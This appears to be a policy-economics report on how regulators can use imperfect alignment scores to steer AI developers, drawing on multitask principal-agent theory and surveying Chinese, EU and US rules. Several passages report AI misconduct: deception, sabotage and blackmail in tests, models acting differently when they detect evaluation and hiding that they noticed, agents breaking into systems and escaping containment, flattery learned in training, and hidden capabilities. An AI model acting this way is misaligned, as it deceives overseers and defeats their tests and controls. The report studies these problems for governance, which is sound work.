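# Regulating AI developers on imperfect measures of alignment: the multitask principal-agent analysis

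## Regulators, AI developers and measures of alignment

The multitask principal-agent model comes from the economics of incentives. In it, an agent does several kinds of work for a principal, who can measure some kinds well and others badly or not at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the model largely to explain how firms pay and organise their employees. A government that wants AI companies to build safe systems faces a similar problem. It can test the systems imperfectly, but it cannot see most of the work that makes them safe. If it bases fines or licences on test results, companies have a reason to move staff and computing power towards whatever the tests measure.

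### Principals, agents and hidden effort

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that takes it on the agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply both terms to AI in *Aligned with Whom?*. They point out that delegation is worthwhile only if the agent has some freedom to act, which economic theory tends to overlook, because principals often delegate to make use of the agent's better knowledge or skill. This freedom also lets the agent pursue its own goals.

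*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, retraces the standard model, in which the principal never sees the agent's effort. She sees a result, such as a month's sales, that depends on effort, luck and measurement error. She can tie pay to that result, and this works better the more closely the result follows the effort she cares about.

School teaching is the usual example. An education authority wants children to learn but cannot observe every classroom, so it might tie teachers' pay to test scores. Such schemes were already disputed when Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam. Both predictions can come true, because teachers may work harder on a narrower set of things. Some teachers also cheat. In 1989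 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

The damage need not show up in the scores. Education Next, an education policy journal, describes a case in which every school gives up three weeks of class time to test preparation. The scores still rank schools and pupils more or less correctly, since all of them lost the same three weeks. A measure can therefore still be used to distinguish good performance from bad while the reward attached to it does harm.

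### The AI system as agent, and the company as agent

Writers on AI use the word "agent" for two different parties. Sometimes the agent is the AI system, and the principal is the company that trained it or the customer who runs it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, for instance, draws on agency law and the economics of agency to analyse systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. They assume that developers care about more qualities in a system's output than any evaluation can score, and that the system has limited computation to spend. From these and a few further assumptions, they prove that the system will underinvest in the qualities that are not scored. Training can also distort the qualities that are scored. If human raters struggle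 to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, training gives too much weight to pleasing them, and the system learns to flatter.

In other analyses, the agent is the company that develops the AI, and the principal is a regulator acting for the public. The economist Fryer explains in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that the regulator often cannot observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that the developer, knowing this, behaves strategically. From here on, "principal" means the regulator and "agent" means the AI developer, unless the text names another pair.

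Not all results about developers and their AI systems apply to regulators and developers. A developer that dislikes how its model behaves can retrain it. A regulator cannot retrain a company, so its position is roughly that of the principal in the classic principal-agent problem, which Korinek and Balwit describe as the case where the principal has little power to change what the agent wants and has to work around that with incentives. The most distinctive part of Wang and Huang's work does not carry over either. They can predict which qualities a system will neglect because software can calculate how the system's training reward responds to each one, but no one has a comparable tool for a company's budget decisions. Their model also fixes the total effort available, whereas a company under pressure can hire more people.

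Economists have written much less about the developer as a regulated agent, and some of what they have written sets the measurement problem aside. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines how profit leads companies along the AI supply chain to invest in safety, and finds that audits and fines increase that investment. But it assumes perfect enforcement and that large enough fines make a proper audit possible. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) does more to account for the regulator's ignorance. In its model, providers know more about their systems than the regulator, who has to judge compliance from a limited sample. Providers who randomise can game some requirements that sound attractive, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users. The theory covers only a single rational provider, however. Much of the evidence on how regulated organisations respond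 to measurement comes from schools, utilities and banks, and each application of it to AI needs its own justification.

The two relations meet in the test result. An alignment test describes the AI system, but the regulator uses it to steer the company.

### What alignment means and how people measure it

In the loosest sense, an AI system is aligned when it does what somebody wants. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where the system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, where it pursues goals consistent with the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer tries to build a résumé filter without racial bias by leaving race out of the data, but the filter picks up the bias from names and addresses. This is a failure of direct alignment because the developer did not get what he wanted. In another, a developer builds a recommendation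 system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment because the system does what its developer intended but harms other people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among the AI system, its user, its developer and society. On that view, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours its developer to society's detriment, for example by creating undue risk.

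Regulators have most reason to care about social alignment, but many of the available tests come closer to measuring direct alignment, because they check a system against a specification of good behaviour that somebody, often the developer, wrote. An alignment measure is any test result or indicator meant to show whether an AI system behaves as intended, and an alignment score is a single numerical measure. In 2026 the main measures were behavioural tests, red-teaming, interpretability checks, monitoring of systems in use, and counts of incidents.

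Behavioural tests put a system in a situation and record what it does. In tests for misalignment, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, researchers usually give a model a goal, along with tools or sensitive information, and then introduce conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. Models have lied, sabotaged tasks and resorted to blackmail in such simulations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that anyone can run on different models to compare them.

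According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied whom the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the models believed they were talking to employees of AI labs, they gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the adaptation harder to spot.

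Red-teaming is more open-ended than a benchmark. People or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. If they fail, the model may be safe or the red team may be weak. Interpretability checks examine the computation inside a model instead of its answers, so in principle they are harder to fool with good answers. However, many interpretability methods need to run on the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an intermediate "gray-box" level of access, at which evaluators see a model's written reasoning or samples of internal logs but do not get full access to its weights.

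Monitoring tracks AI systems in real use after release, rather than in staged tests. It should therefore provide the best evidence of these measures, but it is the least developed. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report found that testing before release still gets far more attention and money, and that monitoring lacks validated methods and even a common vocabulary.

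Incident counts record events that actually happened, but they depend on who reports. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its own models had done it during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Other cases came out more slowly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident of May 2026 involving RubyGems, and had not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office. Over a few weeks that summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents (LawAI, 2026). Regulators cannot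 tell from the count alone whether a cluster like that reflects more dangerous systems or more candid organisations.

Some of the people who build safety benchmarks also doubt them. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one developer did not know whether anyone was using their benchmark. Another had often found such tests lacking and worried that they give companies a false sense of safety. A third saw no clear consequences for a good or bad score, beyond letting a company declare its product okay.

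### Safety work that leaves no trace in a score

Measured safety work raises an alignment score, but a good deal of what a careful developer does is unmeasured safety work, which lowers risk without affecting any score.

Research on failures that nobody has yet seen is the clearest example of work that today's tests do not reward. People can write tests only for problems they have already imagined, and a team looking for new ones may produce nothing for years. Observing deployed systems more would not fully solve this problem. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling real interactions for human review does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

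Internal security culture is even harder to measure. It includes whether engineers report their own mistakes and whether anyone fixes a backup control that has never been needed. Holmström discusses the oil company BP in similar terms. Oil discoveries are easy to measure, and before the Gulf of Mexico spill BP's exploration arm was under pressure to pursue them more aggressively, which he thinks likely contributed to the disaster. A slight delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry almost no risk, so people under pressure readily accept it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

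The score also doesn't measure a company's willingness to delay a release. A company that holds a model back for two months because its staff are uneasy loses revenue, but may end up with the same score as a rival that released its model immediately.

Unmeasured work can shrink even when regulation isn't the cause. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) notes that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, never delivered them, and disbanded the team. A former safety leader there said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This was probably due to commercial pressure and not to any alignment score. But it suggests that unmeasured work has little protection when more visible work competes for the same people and machines.

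Which work is measured can change. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines its subject to include a company's practices as well as its models, and an outsider with enough access could assess its security culture, for example. But that assessment would be a person's judgment, and turning it into a score would bring back many of the same problems.

### Attaching consequences to the result

An incentive is high-powered when much of the agent's payoff depends on the measured result, and low-powered when little of it does. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a freelance writer paid by the word and a staff reporter at the same publication on a fixed wage. A rule that bars a model from the market if its alignment score falls below a line would create a very high-powered incentive. A duty to publish the score, with no further legal effect, would create a low-powered one, although customers and investors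 might still react. Stronger incentives for safety may not produce more safety. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) draws from the multitask model the lesson that weak incentives overall may be best when some tasks are hard to measure.

Gaming is effort that raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* points out that AI makes gaming possible at two levels. A developer can deliberately build a system that behaves well only under test, as Volkswagen did, or a model can learn to do so in training without anyone at the company intending it. The second possibility is a problem for a regulator, because a fine for deceit requires that someone meant to deceive.

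Rules also differ in how a measured result leads to a consequence. An automatic trigger attaches a fixed consequence to the result and leaves no room for judgment. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes something close to this, with separate gates for different qualities, so that high accuracy cannot make up for poor human control. It would also require evidence for every score. Separate gates stop a developer from trading one scored quality against another, but they don't protect qualities that have no gate.

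The alternative is to let officials weigh the results along with what else they know about the company. This makes it harder for developers to aim at a fixed target, but the outcome depends on the officials' competence and independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that placing auditors inside AI companies would be "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

A safety rule can do worse than no rule even without these measurement problems. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that makes general-purpose AI, and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. When the regulator imposes a low safety minimum on the specialist alone, the final product can be less safe than it would be with no regulation. The minimum in that model applies to safety itself, but an actual regulator would have to apply it to scores,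 which developers can raise by making systems safer, by gaming the tests, or by moving people off safety work that no test measures. Yet if scores have no consequences, developers may neglect measured and unmeasured safety work alike. When does tying consequences to alignment scores make AI less safe than not doing so?

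## What current AI rules measure and what depends on the result

Of the main AI rules in force or agreed by December 2026, only China's both set a numerical pass mark for a model's behaviour and control whether the public may use the model. The European Union and several American states require developers to assess their models and report what they find. Developers there are penalised mainly for failing to report, lying or breaking their own promises. The table lists the rules by how closely the consequences depend on the results, from least to most.

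| Rule | What it measures | Who measures | What a bad result costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary, September 2026) | Internal controls, under standards due by 31 January 2027 | Auditors the company hires | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own methods | The developer | Nothing for the result itself; up to $1 million for missing or false reports, or for breaking its own framework |
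| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | The developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation of the reporting duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer, then an independent auditor | An unfavourable audit |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Dangerous capabilities | The developer | Extra safeguards or a delayed release, if the company keeps its word |
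| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk | The developer and outside evaluators; EU officials can also test | Orders to change or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 and filing system | Share of acceptable answers and refusals | The developer, then the regulator | No public launch until the regulator is satisfied |

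### China's pass marks

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025, translated into English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard mainly covers generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, including most public chatbots. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion to pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the rest are commercial violations or violations of people's rights, such as privacy. Developers must build three question banks and test the model on random samples from each.

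| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk, on both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused everything would do well on the first two question banks, so the last one is meant to detect such a model. It has to include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects.

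The 90% mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. The standard requires only 20 questions on some risks, such as disclosing trade secrets. In a bank of 2,000, failing all 20 would lower a model's score by about one percentage point.

Much of the standard has no score. Developers must also audit their code, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change what a model does) and monitor the service after launch. For most of this work, assessors look for plans and records. A developer that did the work badly but kept good records could probably pass.

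The scored part also misses the failures that worry many researchers most. An earlier technical document, from February 2024, told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or create biological weapons. The drafters dropped that passage, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the May 2024 draft written by a pseudonymous analyst, Bit Wise. The final version's list of 31 risks doesn't name these dangers either. The Chinese pass rate therefore measures alignment only in a narrow sense, mostly whether a model follows the state's rules on content.

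### How firms prepare for the tests

Developers write the questions, draw the sample and mark the answers themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that practically nobody had. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advised its customers to aim above the published minimums because provincial regulators often demanded more. It recommended 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. Chance alone would justify aiming above the minimum refusal rate. A model that refuses exactly 95% of the questions it should refuse would fail on a random sample of 300 more than 40% of the time, while one that refuses 97% would fail about 2% of the time.

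Other accounts put the burden much higher. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the latter concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. All these figures predate the final standard, and practice may have changed since.

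One measure the standard recommends is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. The clause does not require those questions to differ from the ones in the final assessment, so a developer can in effect write the test questions, train the model on them and grade the results.

Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard, have also published a bank of 2,100 questions. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, tested 20 models on these and on 203 questions of their own about the Chinese constitution. Three AI judges marked the answers, and their majority verdict matched that of legal experts on 98.8% of a sample of 249. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 98.0%, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 96.8% and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 91.6%. But five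 of the eleven foreign models passed too, and Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%. Foreign developers had little obvious reason to train for this test, so much of it probably overlaps with ordinary safety training. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on the constitution and socialist core values.

The same experiment gives some indication of how informative a pass is. The researchers gave ten models the full text of the constitution and tested whether they could apply its principles to particular situations, without counting a refusal as a success. DeepSeek-7B, with a compliance rate of 86.4%, applied the principles 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower compliance rate, 84.2%, but applied them 98% of the time. Across the ten models, the two results were correlated at about 0.69, so the compliance rate was an informative but far from sufficient measure of the ability to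 apply the principles.

Hostile prompts that told models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse reduced average compliance from 97.0% to 90.6% among the Chinese models and from 88.6% to 61.4% among the foreign ones. The smaller drop among the Chinese models is evidence against the idea that their developers have merely taught them to recognise the standard questions.

### Whether the score decides market access in China

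GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so it does not bind developers by itself. It affects them through a separate duty, under 2023 regulations, to file public-facing services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Scholars have disagreed about whether filing is a simple registration or a licence. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and found that filing worked like a licence for public chatbots. Developers submit their question banks and other documents and give officials accounts for testing the model. If the officials are dissatisfied, the developer retrains the model and tries again.

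Meeting the published marks is therefore probably necessary but not enough. Nobody outside the government knows exactly what the officials test. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, describes a company whose model failed the first round for reasons the company could not determine, then passed after guesswork and adjustment. No model fails permanently, although some companies may spend a long time revising and retesting. The regulator publishes only the successes.

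Many generative AI services have now completed filing in China. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services filed by the end of 2025, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 by 31 October 2026. In Beijing the average filing took two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Most serious applicants therefore probably get through eventually, and a poor result delays them. Delay is still a serious disadvantage in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks.

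Firms that skip the filing also risk enforcement. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against several abuses, including unfiled models. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), on the campaign's first phase, reports action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, but doesn't give the number that lacked a filing. Huawei's app store began checking filing status. In the second phase, which dealt with harmful content, services that refused to correct violations faced warnings, fines, removal or closure, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

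Some local governments also pay companies that successfully file a model. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (崔, 范 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese guide to the filing procedure, lists dozens of local support schemes. Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area gives a company one million yuan for a newly filed model, and Shanghai's Xuhui district offers up to five million yuan in total per company.

Market entry and money both depend on the result, so this is a high-powered incentive. Officials run their own tests and decide when they are satisfied, so the consequences are not quite automatic. CSET's translators also doubt that the regulator can enforce the stricter parts of the standard on companies that compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

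It is harder to tell whether the filing system has drawn effort away from other safety work. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31. This is equally consistent with companies doing little beyond what the filing requires and with companies testing a good deal in private, since the filing system gives them no reason to publish.

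### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act sets no score that a model has to reach.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. They define risk tiers in measurable terms, decide in advance which levels they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. If a model's risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company has committed not to proceed without further measures.

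The Code covers more of alignment than the Chinese standard does. Signatories consider a model's tendencies, such as deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals, as well as its abilities. They also have to guard against models hiding their abilities during evaluation. Another commitment covers some unmeasured safety work by addressing the company's risk culture, such as whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

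Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. It can also test a model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These consequences are severe, but they depend on officials' judgment that a developer has broken its duties, and passing any one test does not settle that question. Developers therefore still have a strong reason to produce convincing evaluations, but less reason to aim for a particular score.

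### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the aim as producing evidence for later policy. On its account, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

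Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to publish required documents, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework, but not for reporting alarming results. Fining developers for not following their frameworks gives the law some influence over their conduct. It also gives them a reason to write the frameworks loosely, since a precise promise is easier to break. Ziosi lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices still open for California.

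The definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Including those cases would have discouraged developers from looking hard for deception in tests, because each discovery could have created a reportable incident.

New York and Illinois built on California's model. New York's deadline for reporting critical incidents is 72 hours, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits start in 2028, and their effect on developers will depend a good deal on whether auditors examine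 how the company works or mostly confirm that the right documents exist.

### Federal commitments in the United States

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Until those standards appear, it is unclear whether the auditors will use scores at all. A company that broke its commitments would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, but no statutory fine.

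An executive order of 2 June 2026 comes closer to measurement. Compliance Week reports that it requires a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme under which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

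### Capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks

The benchmark in that order measures what a model can do, and so do most of the thresholds that companies set for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" in biology, for instance, if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI must then put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it.

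Capability thresholds measure what a model can do, not how aligned it is. A developer wants a high result on China's tests, but a low result against a capability threshold saves it money and time. It can get a low result without falsifying anything, by giving the model fewer tools, spending less effort on prompting it well, or stopping testing early. The EU Code tries to prevent this by requiring evaluators to draw out a model's full abilities.

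In May 2025 Anthropic took the more expensive course and applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. But a company that sets its own threshold can also change it. OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, comes closer to addressing alignment because it covers models that might interfere with attempts to direct them or shut them down.

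### Where the incentives are strong

Of these regimes, only China's already attaches high-powered incentives to something like an alignment score, and that score is mostly about content. The EU can impose heavy penalties, but it bases them on a judgment of the developer's whole conduct. In California and New York, the incentives on scores are weak. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to fall under the main duties, and it punishes bad reporting or broken promises, not a bad result. Legal incentives to game an alignment test are therefore still modest in the United States, though they could grow stronger if the standards due in January 2027 or the Illinois audits come to depend on scores.

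## How a reward for one task draws effort from another

If penalties or market access in the United States or Europe depended on alignment scores, developers would put more work into raising those scores. Their other safety work might shrink, stay the same or grow. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model, which of these happens depends mainly on whether doing more of the measured work makes the unmeasured work harder or easier.

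### The model step by step

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and economists call the list of these amounts an effort vector. Here t₁ is effort on measured safety work and t₂ is effort on unmeasured safety work. This effort gives the principal a benefit B(t₁, t₂) in the form of safety, and it costs the agent C(t₁, t₂), which rises faster the more effort the agent makes. C is the cost minus whatever the agent gains from the work even without a reward, so the first few units of effort can have a negative cost, as they do for someone who enjoys the job.

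The principal sees only a noisy signal of the measured work, x = t₁ + ε, which contains no information about t₂. The error ε has mean zero and variance σ². For an alignment score, the error might come from which questions were sampled or from a red team's luck.

She then pays the agent αx + β. The rate α is the strength of the incentive, and β is a fixed sum. For a regulator, α might be how much a fine falls for each extra point on a test, and β a flat licence fee.

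Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gave a reason beyond mathematical convenience for making a payment rise in a straight line with the result. They found that a linear rule is best when the agent can adjust its effort as results come in, partly because such an agent can exploit a more complicated rule. A salesperson with a yearly target, for instance, can coast once she has reached it. They later acknowledged that the model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Dangerous failures of AI systems could take longer than that to appear.

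Finally, the model assumes that the agent is averse to risk, to a degree measured by r. An uncertain payment is worth ½rσ²α² less to the agent than its average. Strong incentives therefore have a drawback even if nobody games the measure, because they expose the agent to more luck. The combined gain to both parties is B − C − ½rσ²α². The fixed sum β drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. The best rule maximizes this combined gain, given that the agent will divide its effort to suit itself.

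Parts of this model fit a regulator poorly. An employer has to compensate workers for their effort, but a regulator rarely compensates a company, so it may care only about safety and ignore the company's costs. A very large company may also not be very averse to the risk of a fine. Holmstrom and Milgrom address this second point by noting that if the agent can waste resources on manipulating the measure, that waste can replace the cost of risk in the model and lead to exactly the same incentives.

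### The best reward when one task goes unmeasured

The agent adds measured work until the last unit costs it α, and adds unmeasured work until the last unit costs it nothing on balance. Suppose the regulator raises the reward just enough to get one more unit of measured work. If the two tasks compete for the same resources, unmeasured work is now more expensive, and the developer cuts it by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. Safety rises by B₁ because of the extra measured work and falls by B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ because of the work the developer dropped. The reward is at its best level when this net gain just covers the cost of the extra effort and the extra risk:

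α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The table defines each symbol and shows how increasing its value changes the best reward when the tasks compete and the reward is above zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect of a higher value on the best reward |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ | Safety gained from one more unit of measured work | Raises it |
| B₂ | Safety gained from one more unit of unmeasured work | Lowers it |
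| C₁₂ | How much a unit of one task adds to the cost of the next unit of the other | Usually lowers it |
| C₂₂ | How fast the cost of unmeasured work climbs | Usually raises it, because the developer drops less of that work |
| C₁₁ | How fast the cost of measured work climbs | Lowers it if there is noise, because the developer responds less to each unit of reward |
| r | The developer's aversion to risk | Lowers it |
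| σ² | Noise in the measure | Lowers it |

If C₁₂ is zero, the tasks do not affect each other's cost, and the formula reduces to the single-task one, B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁). The value of the unmeasured work then has no effect on the reward.

The formula can also produce a negative reward, when the work lost is worth more than the work gained. The regulator would then want to penalise good scores. This would be hard to carry out, because an agent can usually do badly on purpose. Where it can do so freely, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best reward can be zero even with a perfectly accurate measure. AI companies already face a similar penalty in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high result is expensive. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its safety framework in February 2026. Under the old version, reaching a higher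 threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

### A worked example

Take a developer whose effort costs ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂. The last term makes the two tasks compete. The developer has its own reasons to do safety work, worth 3 per unit of either task, and the rule adds α per unit of measured work. It therefore maximises

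(3 + α)t₁ + 3t₂ − (½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂)

The solution is t₁ = 2 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 2 − 2α/3. Suppose that safety is t₁ × t₂, so that each kind of work is useless without the other, and that the score contains no noise.

| Reward α | Measured work t₁ | Unmeasured work t₂ | Total effort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

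With no reward, the developer does two units each of measured work (t₁) and unmeasured work (t₂). A further unit of unmeasured work then costs t₂ + ½t₁ = 3, which is what it is worth to the developer. When the reward raises measured work to 3 units, that cost rises to 3.5, and the developer cuts unmeasured work until the cost is back to 3.

At first the reward improves safety. Starting from two units of each kind of work, another unit of measured work adds 2 to safety, while losing the half unit of unmeasured work it displaces subtracts only 1. As unmeasured work becomes scarcer, each unit lost does more damage. Safety peaks at a reward of 0.75, a quarter of the developer's own motive, where the gain and the loss are equal. At 1.5, safety is back where it started. At 3, the developer does 50% more work than it did without any rule, but its system is not safe at all. Its score has tripled,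 so a regulator who could see only the score would think the policy was a great success.

A regulator who also counted the developer's costs, as the formula does, would set a lower reward, about 0.43. Noise and risk aversion would lower it further. If rσ² were 4/3, the best reward would be 0.3.

A pass mark would also draw effort from unmeasured work in this example. Suppose the regulator pays nothing but bars any model whose developer has done less than 4 units of measured work. A developer that wants to stay in the market does 4 units and cuts unmeasured work to 1, just as it would for a reward of 1.5. The displacement depends on how much measured work the rule brings about, whether through payments, fines or a licence. A pass mark does limit the displacement, because the developer gains nothing by doing more measured work than the mark requires. This is somewhat reassuring about China's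 filing system, although developers there aim well above the published marks to be sure of passing.

The numbers are invented, and calculating safety by multiplying the two kinds of work is a strong assumption. If safety were the sum of the two, it would equal total effort in the table, and the strongest reward would be best.

### When the best reward is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom also identify a case in which any reward does harm. They wanted to explain why people who hire a contractor to remodel their home rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. In their Proposition 1, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

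The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not the quality of his work, which includes courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. The contractor can move hours freely between punctuality and quality, and he finds an hour of either equally burdensome. Under a fixed wage he will work a certain number of hours without further encouragement, and because he doesn't care how he divides them, he is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor loses some of it for every hour he spends on quality. He therefore stops spending any time on quality, and without quality the job is worthless. A penalty for punctuality would be no better, since he would then spend no time on finishing promptly and would work less overall.

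This is an extreme case of the equal-compensation principle. If an agent can divide its effort freely and unobserved, the principal must pay the same for an extra unit of effort on each task, or the agent will put no effort into the worse-paid task. Here the principal cannot pay for quality, so she can keep the rewards equal only by paying nothing extra for speed.

The result depends on the unmeasured task being essential and on the contractor doing some work without extra pay. Earlier single-task models usually left out the second assumption because it did not change their results, but without it there is no case for a fixed wage. If the developer in the worked example had no motive of its own, it would do no unmeasured work, and safety would be zero however large or small the reward.

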